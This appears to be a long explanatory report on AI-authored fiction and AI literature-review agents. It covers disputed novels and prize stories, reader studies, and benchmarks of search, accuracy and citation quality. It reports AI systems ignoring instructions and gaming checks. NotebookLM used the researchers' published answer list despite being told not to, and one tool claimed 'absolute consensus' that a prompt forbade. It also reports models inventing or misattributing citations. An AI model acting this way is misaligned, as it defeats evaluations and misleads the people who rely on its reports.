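Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, a leading international publisher, released a British edition in November and planned an American one for May 2026. In March 2026 it cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one after what it called a "lengthy investigation", according to The Daily Beast's *Publisher Pulls Horror Novel After Readers Raise Major Problem*. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that a test run by Pangram's founder suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI. In a comment reproduced in The Daily Dot's *The book is dead*, she wrote that someone from her writing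 group had edited the self-published version and might have run parts of it through an AI tool. The test cannot settle whether AI wrote the text or heavily edited it, because a detector may flag both.

Jerry Falade's first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, attracted fourteen bidders and a reported $2 million deal with Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, before his agents withdrew it. UA.News' *Falade loses $2m deal over unverified manuscript provenance* reports that the agents initially decided against using an AI detector because they found his explanations convincing, but that some details of his account changed at a meeting on 29 July 2026. In an email quoted in Substack's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, one agent told publishers that the agency could no longer verify how the manuscript had developed.

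Falade denies the accusation. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes the dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages he cites in his defence. He has also posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He objects that Black authors whose work attracts attention face suspicion, while well-known white authors who admit using AI do not. Nobody has established that AI wrote the book, and outsiders cannot judge the text because it is unpublished.

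The third case includes evidence from the author's files. Boréal, a Quebec publisher, released Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* in March 2026 after about five months of editing. *L'affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise* (Crouzet, 2026) reports that Grasset published the novel in France and eighteen other publishers bought rights. In September, critics accused Orélien of generating the novel with AI, citing statistical analysis of the text. Boréal first defended him, then commissioned an outside examination of his drafts.

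On 21 October, Boréal announced that the examination had found AI tags in some documents' metadata, the hidden information stored with a file. *IA et Thélyson Orélien* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports that Boréal stopped reprinting the novel and cut ties with Orélien, but acknowledged that it did not know how much of the text AI had produced or altered. The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

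Orélien says the story is his and denies that AI wrote the novel. According to Solym's *Thélyson Orélien* (2026), he told the newspaper Libération that he had used digital tools for historical research and translation. He has separately admitted plagiarism in earlier texts. In *Demain, on regardera Thélyson Orélien comme un pionnier* (2026), Crouzet points out that a file could acquire such a tag if the author only used AI to correct the manuscript. The tags are better evidence of AI use than a detector score, but they do not show who wrote the sentences.

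Keeping drafts may not protect an author either. In November 2026, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent over suspected AI use in *Wild Horse Country*, although she had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she denies using AI. The publicist Kathleen Schmidt asked why the AI detector Pangram had flagged the novel when two other detectors had not.

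None of these disputes proves that a selective publisher bought a novel written mostly by AI. They also give little reason to think the texts were bad, since professionals had admired all of them before anyone raised the question of AI. Publishers have reasons to refuse AI text even when they like it. For example, the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, so a publisher might not be able to stop others from copying a mostly machine-written novel.

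Publicly known cases are also a poor guide to how often publishers accept AI-written books. The novelist Lincoln Michel told Substack that many imprints had quietly pulled books or had authors rewrite them because of AI use, and a book that nobody suspected would not be counted either. According to The Week, Michel has also written that publishers have released "more than a few" books written partly or entirely by AI, with disclosure and for artistic purposes. It is much less clear whether publishers have released an ordinary commercial novel written mostly by AI.

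For non-fiction, a publisher's acceptance is also weak evidence of accuracy. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, was published with a few quotations that AI had invented or misattributed. AI had produced only part of the book, but Rosenbaum is working with editors to audit all its citations, according to The Telegraph India.

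## Whether readers and judges find the writing good

Someone who calls an AI-written story good may mean that she enjoyed it, or that it could pass for a person's work. A prize judge usually means that it has literary merit, which includes qualities such as originality, depth and a distinctive voice. There is no agreed way to measure merit. The author of the ten books might be content with an eleventh that readers enjoy, but critics will judge it on merit.

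People can enjoy fiction that no judge would consider for a prize. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared, and found that over a third involved generating fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of this fiction. Some asked for variations on the same story for months, presumably because they liked the results.

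Readers can also prefer human writing even when they can't reliably identify it. In Ferstler and colleagues' study of translated novels, experienced readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had translated a passage in 34 of 60 attempts, little better than guessing. Yet when they chose between unlabelled versions, they preferred the published human translation 67.6% of the time, according to Vlasiuk's *Traduction par IA : “Le métier, l'artisanat du texte, reste invisible aux juges”* (2026). Because translators don't have to invent a plot, this result concerns only the prose.

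### What labels do to ratings

In a blind comparison, readers rate, rank or choose between texts without being told which ones a machine wrote, though they may guess. To measure the effect of telling them, researchers keep the text the same and change only the label.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested whether naming the author changes how readers rate a story. It used two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. The researchers recruited 300 Americans and excluded 46, nearly all because they could not recall the label afterwards. The other 254 rated their story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it.

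The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The label explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the results are compatible with the AI label lowering ratings by about 0.6 points or raising them slightly. A very large drop is unlikely, at least for short, cheerful stories by unknown authors.

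The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it had the AI label, but enthusiasts were not. An author whose readers dislike AI could therefore lose more by disclosing its use than the average effect suggests.

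*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which readers rated texts higher when the label said a person had written them. It also cites another study from that year in which non-experts did worse than chance at telling AI poems from those of well-known poets, and rated the AI poems more favourably.

### Blind tests of short fiction

Asano and Bastos ran a blind test with Japanese fiction. They took the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers, each a few hundred characters long, and prepared four endings for each: the writer's original, one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one that it wrote from detailed instructions, and one that it wrote with the writer, contributing roughly half. In July and August 2024, 58 readers, most of whom wrote fiction or had studied literature, ranked the four endings of every story.

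An ending got 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so each type would average 5.5 if readers had no preference. The collaborative endings averaged 5.8 points, the human ones 5.6, those written from detailed instructions 5.4 and those written from the opening alone 5.2.

Asano and Bastos report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The collaborative endings scored higher than those written from the opening alone (d = 0.56), and the difference was statistically significant. They also scored higher than the detailed-instruction endings (d = 0.39) and the human endings (d = 0.20), but those differences were not significant. With 25 stories, the study could easily have missed real differences of that size, so it does not show that these three kinds of ending are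 equally good.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human writers. Some of their continuations came from early in a longer work and seemed to skip over events, while ChatGPT-4 wrote an ending to fit the passage.

The spread of the scores may matter more to a publisher than the averages. The human endings drew both the most enthusiastic readers and the harshest critics, whereas few readers loved or hated the collaborative ones. In later discussions with seven of the participants, some called the collaborative endings polished but unoriginal. The sample is small, but if they are right, AI help makes a story safer without making it better. A novel needs some readers who like it enough to buy it and tell their friends, even if others dislike it, and an ending that most people rank second may not win such readers.

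These results are for a 2024 model given ordinary prompts. In the experiment with fine-tuned models, however, expert readers modestly preferred the machine's passages to human imitations of the same author.

None of these experiments had readers compare whole novels. Reading time is an obvious obstacle, since sixty people would need about 800 hours in total to read one pair of full-length novels, and one pair would be weak evidence about AI novels in general. The blind comparisons cover sentences, scenes and short endings, but not whether readers would keep enjoying a novel over hundreds of pages.

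### What distinguishes AI stories apart from style

An editor can remove clichés from a machine's draft, and fine-tuning can prevent many of them. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI stories would still be recognisable without such clues. They took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave every prompt to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The full set had about 61,600 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

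They then had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of the stories in a standard form. It compared the versions written from the same prompt and proposed questions that would tell them apart, such as how often the story jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices resolve the plot. After removing duplicates, they had 304 questions, or features, and Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them for every story. They trained a classifier to distinguish human from AI stories using the 257 features that do not concern style.

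They measured its success by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision P (the share of stories the classifier puts in the class that belong there) and recall R (the share of the class that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier had a macro-F1 of 93.2% without the style features and 96.0% with them. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for AI stories, so labelling every story as AI would score only about 45%, despite being right five times in six. Russell and colleagues also had software rewrite the clichés and overblown passages in 278 Gemini stories, which lowered the score on those stories only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

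| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

The models seem to have overlearned the advice to show feelings rather than name them. They describe a character's chest tightening where a human author might write that the character was afraid. But their narrators tend to state themes outright.

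These differences do not show that the AI stories are worse. Aesop's fables also lack subplots and state their morals outright, and Russell and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they preferred. The comparison made the human stories more likely to seem varied, because editors had selected them for publication, while each model made a single attempt at a prompt that might not have mentioned the original's flashbacks or subplots. But the results suggest that the author should check a machine's draft of her eleventh book for missing subplots and a heroine who is too admirable, because fixing these means rewriting many chapters, whereas stock phrases are easy to cut.

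### Whether AI stories are all alike

An AI novel could be good even if thousands of others resembled it, but the similarity would be a problem for a publisher releasing many of them. Researchers disagree about how similar AI stories are, partly because they measure different things.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, measured how unique plots were and found that plot elements recurred across AI stories, while human plots were rarely recreated, according to the summary in Wilkens (2026), *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*. Russell and colleagues also found less variety among AI stories. On the narrative features they measured, human stories were about a fifth further from the human average than AI stories were from their own model's average. Of the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual for 58% of prompts, against 17% expected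 by chance. The 58% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts a story as unusual if few others in the collection are like it, and five-sixths of them came from AI.

Wilkens found the opposite under some conditions. He had GPT-5 write 2,300 opening chapters of literary, science fiction and mystery novels, using detailed prompts. Each prompt asked for originality and a plan, and included a short biography of an imaginary author modelled on a real one. He also had GPT-5 write chapters from a one-line request for the first chapter of a novel. He then computed an embedding for each text and compared the texts in each genre two at a time. For texts with embeddings a and b,

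similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and a lower average means a more varied group.

| Genre | Human novels | GPT-5, detailed prompts | GPT-5, one-line prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated for literary prizes | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.665 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.610 | 0.657 |

With detailed prompts, the AI chapters were more varied than the human novels. With one-line prompts, they were less varied.

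An embedding reflects subject, setting and voice as well as plot. Suppose a ferry captain in Lagos finds a letter revealing a secret brother in one story, and a baker in Lisbon finds a similar letter in another. The stories would score as similar on a measure of shared plot elements, but their embeddings could be far apart. The two findings can therefore both be correct. Detailed prompts may give a model new places, people and voices while it still builds its plots in the same few ways. Applying StoryScope's questions to Wilkens's chapters would test this.

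Two further reasons count against concluding that GPT-5 is more inventive than novelists. First, much of the variety came from the prompts, which used biographies based on 233 real authors. Chapters written from the same biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than any figure in the table. Second, Wilkens represented each human novel by the average of its parts, but each AI text by a single chapter. Averaging tends to smooth out what is peculiar to any one part, which could make the novels look more alike than their chapters are. He checked that the openings of human novels resemble the whole books, but this does not rule out the problem.

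An author who simply asks for a novel will probably get something close to the model's default. The detailed prompts did better because they included specific material, and an author with ten books has plenty of it.

### Prizewinners suspected of using AI

The experiments lack expert judges who read complete works without knowing how the writers produced them. Literary prizes have such judges, but in two prize disputes in 2026, outsiders cannot be sure how the works were written.

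Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". The literary magazine Granta published it in May 2026 with the four other regional winners, chosen from 7,806 entries. Readers soon pointed to phrasing they associated with AI, and the detector Pangram rated the story 100% AI-generated. It also flagged all of a second winning story and part of a third, whose author denies using AI. Nazir also denied the accusation, saying that a health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates to his phone and then edits lightly, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026).

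The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It said it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", as The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) reports. Nazir then won the overall prize. The chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called his story original and deeply moving, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Granta stopped publishing the prize's winners, and the foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to review its rules.

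Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. A 2023 Stanford study supports the general concern, finding that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. But those were older detectors, and Pangram flagged none of the prize's winning stories from earlier years, many of them by writers from the same regions. If regional English alone caused the flags, some of those stories should have been flagged too. This check is not decisive either, because the older stories had been online for years and Pangram may have been trained on them as examples of human writing.

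The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute. In October 2026, Vauhini Vara alleged in The Atlantic that generative AI might have written the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. The prize's trustees opened a review, interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and hired an independent forensic investigator to examine the files. The Caine Prize's *Press* page reports four drafts representing up to 27 hours of work, and documents showing how the story developed between April and June 2025. On 11 November, the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI, that the award stood and that they considered the matter closed.

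Drafts and interviews show how someone worked more directly than a detector score does. They cannot prove where every sentence came from, because a writer could copy in text from elsewhere, but nobody has publicly shown that either author did.

Both reviews concluded that Nazir and Kundizeza wrote their own stories. If they are right, these cases show that people and software can mistake good human writing for AI writing, but they aren't evidence of what AI can do. If a model had written one of the stories, it would have shown that AI can win over expert judges, but not how often, because nobody knows how many of the entries were AI-written.

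The same problem arises with a novel, Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*. Inventa's *From Goncourt To AI* (2026) reports that French critics largely admired it. It also won the Fnac novel prize, which readers and booksellers award. UNN's *Goncourt Prize winner admits using AI in novel* (2026) reports that the Académie Goncourt then removed it from the longlist for France's leading literary prize, saying that AI had in all likelihood produced a significant part of it. Orélien denies this, but his Canadian publisher has since said that new evidence indicates he used AI in writing the book.

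People kept buying the book after the accusation. French sales rose from 65,000 copies at the end of September to more than 100,000 by the end of October, according to OhmyNews' *반전에 반전... 프랑스 문학계 뒤흔든 'AI 파문'의 전말*. One reader wrote that the affair had spoiled the experience but that the book was still powerful. Another did not care about the accusation and challenged anyone to produce such a book with AI alone. Both readers were responding to their beliefs about the author as well as to the text, which a blind test is meant to prevent.

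### Prizes for work that openly uses AI

Cases in which writers disclose their use of AI are better evidence, but the AI's share of the text is often small. According to The Standard's *France's top literary prize winner defends 'playful' use of AI* (2026), Philippe Jaenada, who won the 2026 Goncourt, hid one ten-word AI-generated sentence in his novel and has received dozens of guesses about which it is. Asano and Bastos mention a prizewinning Japanese novel by Rie Qudan in which about 5% of the text is AI-generated.

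Their strongest example is "The Land of Machine Memory", which won a prize in a national competition in China that allowed AI. Its author, a professor named Yang, used 66 prompts to generate about 40,000 characters in three hours, then cut them to 5,900. The wording came largely from a model, so a model can supply the prose of a prizewinning short story, but Yang contributed a great deal by discarding about 85% of what it wrote.

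The new Prix Pascal accepts unpublished French fiction manuscripts of 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, that people have written with AI. Entrants must declare the model and the agents or prompts they used, and submit the short idea from which the book began. A jury of five judges the manuscripts anonymously on literary quality (Prix Pascal, 2026). *IA : “Je vois dans cette asymétrie une forme de patriarcat sans patriarche* (Lequette, 2026) reports that entries closed on 30 November 2026 and that the organisers plan to name the winner on 15 December.

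The winner will be a short novel with a declared method, unlike any of the disputed books. But every entry is written with AI, so the winner could be the best of the entries and still be poor. A more informative contest would include novels written without AI and not tell the jury which they were.

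## Keeping up with current research

Suppose the author wants her eleventh book, which returns to prisons, to reflect current research. Someone has to find the new studies, report their findings accurately, judge which ones matter, and revise earlier conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. An assistant can be good at some of these tasks and bad at others. It might find every study but misreport half of them, or report them all accurately but give a weak study as much space as a strong one.

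Nobody can read all the new research. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, adds about 2,700 articles a day, according to *Beyond text*. A language model reads much faster than a person, but PubMed added more than 400,000 articles between Claude Fable 5.2's June cut-off and early December 2026. The model can learn about those only by searching.

Models that don't search are also unreliable about older work. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had models answer research questions and list their sources from memory. Of the papers GPT-4o listed, about 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist.

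### How a literature agent works

Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar, a system that answers questions using scientific papers. If the author asks whether longer prison sentences deter burglary, OpenScholar searches its own collection with the full question. It also has a language model turn the question into keywords for an academic search engine, which handles long questions badly.

The collection holds 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages, each with an embedding. The software retrieves the 100 passages closest to the question, then adds papers from the keyword search and a web search. A second small model reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. This takes longer than comparing embeddings but is more accurate. Without this ranking step, the citation score of the version built on GPT-4o fell from 39.5 to 22.9 out of 100.

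The ranking also favours papers with many citations. This helps filter out obscure work but makes the latest research harder to find, because new papers have had little time to collect citations.

The main model then reads the best passages (ten for questions that need several papers) and drafts an answer with citations. It writes up to three criticisms of the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it looks for claims without a source and adds citations where a passage supports them, but it does not delete the claims it cannot support.

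Other agents choose their next step as they go. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes a search for papers on summarising videos with reinforcement learning, with 11 correct papers to find. An agent called PaperScout found nine with its first four searches and the other two by following citation links from papers it already had. Two other agents found eight and seven.

### How much of the literature agents find

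To measure how much an agent misses, researchers need a list of what it should have found. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, used as their list the 19 studies behind a table in a 2006 review of a heart-muscle protein. They ran seven commercial research agents five times each. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the studies on average, GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised literature agent, found 29.5%. Results also varied between runs of the same agent, with Opus 4.8 finding 37% of the studies in its worst run and 74% in its best.

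In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They asked five tools to find every paper that uses the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier manual review had found 102 such papers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15. All five tools together found 57.

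Most of the shortfall was due to limited access to papers. At first, one publisher's website blocked Claude Code entirely, even though most of the publisher's papers were free to read. When the researchers logged in to their university library and repeated the search, Codex found 82 papers and Claude Code found 79. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, so a phrase search cannot find them.

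The test was unusually hard in one way, because 84 of the 102 papers mention the plume only in passing. Missing those would do little harm to most reviews. But without the login, each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 papers that discuss it in depth.

The tools did better on recent work, which matters most for keeping up. Together, the five tools found 78% of the papers from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. With the library login, Claude Code alone found 93% of the papers from 2020 onward.

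Searching for a phrase is easier than searching for ideas that might help with an unsolved problem. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, tested the second kind of search. They gave agents 476 research problems from computer science papers, with the solutions removed, and asked for earlier work that would help. They scored each list with a measure called nDCG@10, which gives more credit for useful papers near the top:

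nDCG@10 = (sum of rel(i) / log₂(i + 1) for ranks i = 1 to 10) / (the highest possible sum)

In the simplest version, rel(i) is 1 if the paper at rank i is useful and 0 otherwise. The best agent scored 0.284. If at least ten useful papers exist, a list with useful papers only in first and tenth place would get the same score. Agents were better at finding one relevant paper than at assembling a varied set of them.

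### Whether the reports are accurate and useful

To compare OpenScholar with human experts, Asai and colleagues had twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answer 108 questions in their own fields, which took an average of 56 minutes per answer. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with machine answers, without judging answers to their own questions. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time and the human answers 23% of the time, with the rest tied. When OpenScholar used a much smaller model, they preferred its answers 51% of the time and the human answers 37% of the time. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time, compared with 54% for the human answers.

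The experts mostly liked OpenScholar's broader coverage, but its answers were also longer. Its two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the human answers averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is not enough to check many citations. The result is good evidence that researchers find such answers useful, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate than an expert's.

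Asai and colleagues also tested PaperQA2, a literature agent from 2024 that used GPT-4o to rank and summarise passages. It scored 45.6 for correctness on computer science questions, compared with 51.1 for the small version of OpenScholar and 57.7 for the version with GPT-4o. PaperQA2 was at some disadvantage because the researchers could not give it papers behind paywalls.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic task. AI systems received the abstract of a recent paper and had to write its "related work" section, which describes earlier research on the subject. The researchers compared the results with the published sections of 63 papers. OpenAI's DeepResearch did best overall, but it included only 39% of the essential facts and 19% of the important references.

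Another system covered 31% of the essential facts when it had to search for references, and 53% when it was given the important ones directly. Poor searching explains much of what was missing, but even with the right papers, the system left out almost half of the essential facts. These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because the models were from 2025 and a published section is only one of several good ways to describe a field.

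The newest tests suggest that models now copy information accurately but often misjudge its context. When Romanov and colleagues supplied the papers and a detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 extracted 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly. Across all seven models tested, the measurements were almost always right, but the protein preparation used for each measurement was identified correctly only 80.7% of the time. The models also exposed several mistakes in the human reviewers' original table.

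Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave three tools all 102 papers. Every quotation in Codex's and Claude Code's results tables was word for word. All three tools identified the 18 papers that discuss the Spanish plume in depth, but Claude Code also put 40% of the passing mentions in that group, and Codex put in 79%. An author who relied on these tables would greatly overestimate how much researchers have studied the subject.

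The tools then wrote literature reviews, and two experts graded them without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts gave every tool higher marks for accuracy than for insight. One gave all three tools between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight. The other was more generous and gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight. The prompt was partly responsible for the lower insight marks, since it strictly forbade unsupported claims and did not encourage interpretation. One tool still claimed "absolute consensus" where the papers did not show it, although the prompt expressly forbade this.

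### Citations that are invented and citations that do not fit

Suppose a draft chapter contains the claim that longer prison sentences reduce burglary, with a citation to a 2021 paper. If the citation is invented, anyone can discover this by searching for the paper's title. If the paper exists but its results show no effect on burglary, someone has to read it to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

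The leading models now rarely invent references when they can search. Romanov and colleagues checked every paper that their seven agents cited. Five agents, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, invented none. But 29% of the papers cited by GLM-5.2 and 45% of those cited by Qwen3.7-Plus did not exist.

Unsupported claims are a more stubborn problem. Patel and colleagues used two measures:

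citation precision = citations whose source supports a claim in the sentence / all citations

claim coverage = sentences whose sources support every claim / all sentences

In practice, the researchers also counted sources cited in the sentences just before and after. A long report with a single sound citation would have perfect precision and very poor coverage. DeepResearch scored 40% for precision and 14% for coverage. The researchers' own system, which filtered and ranked its sources more carefully, scored 94% for precision and 90% for coverage using GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. An LLM judge graded both systems.

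Some errors would pass a quick check. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, Google's NotebookLM attributed a quotation to a real article on the right subject. The quoted sentence was also real, but it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

Fabricated references have also reached published papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found that 4,046 were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

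Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated much higher rates. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how far the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science papers. They also estimated that the four collections they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Of the invented references in a set of biology preprints, 85% were still in the versions that journals published.

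For biomedical journals in 2025, Zhao and colleagues' rate of fabricated references is roughly thirty times the rate implied by Topaz's figures. The two teams counted different things. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Its count is therefore probably too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include some real works that the databases don't list, if authors now cite more of them than they used to. The steep rise that both teams found is more certain than either rate.

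Computing conferences have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at a leading conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

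### Repeating and updating systematic reviews

A systematic review answers one question by following a fixed plan. Researchers search several databases, screen every result against stated criteria, and extract the same information from each study that qualifies. Many reviews then combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. A review can take a team months or years, so reviews are often out of date. The fixed plan makes it easier to check an AI system's work.

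*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested a system, otto-SR, on 32,357 search results from five reviews. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while pairs of human researchers kept 81.7%. Both the system and the humans rejected about 98% of the studies that did not belong. Otto-SR also extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for human researchers.

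The researchers then had otto-SR repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, in two days. According to a later abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The original teams did not necessarily miss all 50 extra studies, because an update also includes newer work. After two people checked the output, two reviews had gained a statistically significant result and one had lost one.

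Other tests are less favourable. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 422 published meta-analyses and a collection of about 140,000 articles. Systems had to find the right studies, state the criteria for including them and write the conclusions. Xie and colleagues concluded that existing systems are "far from perfect". Finding more of the right studies at the start did not always lead to better selection afterwards, and the systems' criteria could differ a lot from the experts'.

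The two studies are compatible if models are better at applying criteria than at choosing them. The difficulty also depends on the kind of information. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.0 with a human review of 536 papers and found that the model was about 82% accurate. Accuracy on individual items ranged from 32% to 100% and was lower for more complex or subjective ones.

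### Judging which research matters

A good research assistant also has a sense of which results will hold up and which will matter. BrainBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested part of this by presenting two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one with a changed result. Language models picked the real one about 81% of the time, and human experts about 63%. But this is easier than picking out the important papers from a month's research, because the rest of the abstract gives clues to the result.

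A model may also have seen the answer in training, a problem known as leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Removing credit for those answers changed the models' ranking.

The simplest precaution is to test a model only on papers that came out after its cut-off. If the model can search, researchers also have to limit what it can find. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire new research, blocks the web and hides everything published after the paper in question. Telling a system not to look may not work. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard NotebookLM's search results because it had used their published list of answers despite being told not to.

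Researchers can also measure how much leakage raises scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) did this for forecasts of real events. It used pairs of otherwise identical models and planted information about the outcomes in one of each pair. If P is the forecast probability and Y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then

effect of leakage = average (P − Y)² without the leak − average (P − Y)² with it

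Suppose an event happened, and the clean model gave it a 60% chance while the model exposed to leaked information gave it 90%. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, so leakage accounts for the difference of 0.15. The effect grew as the researchers planted more information, and it was largest on hard questions. Tests of research judgement could use the same method.

Comparing scores on papers from before and after a certain date is easier to do but harder to interpret. *Reconstruction* (2026) asked models to work out a paper's main idea from its bibliography. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers up to 31 January 2026 and 12.0 on later ones. The model may have seen some of the earlier papers in training, or the later papers may have been harder.

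*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' research choices with those in papers from January to August 2026. Two models from 2025, whose training ended before the papers appeared, matched the researchers' citations 22% of the time and their ideas 26% of the time. Four models from 2026, which might have seen some of the papers, scored 28% on citations and 14% on ideas. All these scores were far below the human level, and having seen the papers in training would not explain such low results.

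This is fairly good evidence that models do not share researchers' taste, but researchers' taste may be wrong. A model that preferred neglected but important questions would also score badly. To find out whether a model can pick the papers that will matter in five years, someone would have to record its choices now and check them then.

### When a paper is retracted after the summary

Suppose an agent summarises the research on deterrence for the author in March 2026 and relies heavily on one large study. In September, the journal retracts the study because its data were fabricated. The summary was accurate when the agent wrote it, but its main conclusion no longer has good support.

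Most of the evaluations above would not catch a citation to a retracted paper. The paper exists and its text still supports the claim, so the citation would not count as invented or lower citation precision. DeepScholar-Bench hides everything published after a certain date to prevent leakage, including any later retraction notice. MetaSyn treats the studies in the original review as the right answer, so a system would lose marks for leaving out a study that a journal had since retracted.

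In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles. Depending on the model, they wrongly said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. False alarms were very rare, with at most 55 in a test of 34,070 sound articles. Such a model is almost no help in finding retracted papers, and no model can know from its training about retractions made after its cut-off.

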